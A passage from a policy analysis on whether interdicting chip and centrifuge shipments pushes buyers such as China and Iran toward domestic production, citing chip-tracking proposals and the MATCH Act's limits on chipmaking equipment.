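Interdiction may also encourage the buyer to make the goods at home. Iran learned to produce most of its centrifuge components, so losing a shipment then did it much less harm. Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses this to argue for tracking chips. It says that officials who can see where chips are could approve more exports instead of restricting whole regions.

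The evidence so far suggests that enforcement does not drive Chinese chip production. Tang and Tran find that permission to buy H200s does not appear to have changed China's effort to replace American technology. If a large legal supply made so little difference, losing some smuggled chips is unlikely to make much more.

Chips will also be harder for China to make than rotors were for Iran. Iranian workshops could produce centrifuge parts once they had drawings and good metal, while the most advanced chips require machines that very few companies build. The MATCH Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would restrict the sale and servicing of such machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Faisal reports that it would give partner countries 150 days to bring their own rules into line.
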